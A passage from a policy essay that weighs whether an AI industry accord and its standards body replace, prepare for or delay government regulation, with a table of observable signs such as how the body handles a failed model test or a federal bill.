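Hassabis originally planned self-regulation as a step toward public regulation. Companies would try out the tests voluntarily, and the government would then make the reliable ones compulsory. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg likewise called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. Governments can regulate faster if working tests and trained auditors already exist.

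The third view is that self-regulation delays law, whatever its founders intend. Lawmakers who can point to an accord and a standards body feel less pressure to legislate, and the companies gain time to become richer and harder to regulate. But the slow progress since September is poor evidence that the companies caused the delay. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes, and his administration failed to agree on federal supervision of the new authority.

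The three views make different predictions, some of which outsiders will be able to check in 2027.

| What to watch | If it is a substitute | If it is a step | If it is a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member fails a test | The body holds back the model, and the member obeys | The body reports the failure to a public authority | The body changes the test or keeps quiet |
| A strong federal bill comes to a vote | Members say it is unnecessary, and their safety record supports them | Members support it and offer their standards as a draft | Members cite the body as a reason to wait |
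| State laws | They add little to what members already do | Members accept them until federal rules are as strict | Members ask Congress to cancel them in return for voluntary promises |
| A developer refuses to join | Customers and insurers desert it | The law brings it in | It carries on, and members relax their own rules to keep up |

The row on state laws may be the most useful, because a company has to take a public position when Congress considers overriding them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes any broad federal override of state law and presents his five principles as a minimum. That fits the second view better than the third. Anthropic's narrow conditions for halting a model fit the second view less well, and what a company's lobbyists ask for in private may differ from what its chief executive writes.

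A failed test would reveal even more, but outsiders may never hear of one. INPO keeps its ratings secret so that operators will be frank with its inspectors, and an AI authority could justify secrecy the same way. The public can accept that secrecy in nuclear power because a federal agency has its own inspectors at the plants. The three companies' plan, as reported in September, is not backed by such an agency.
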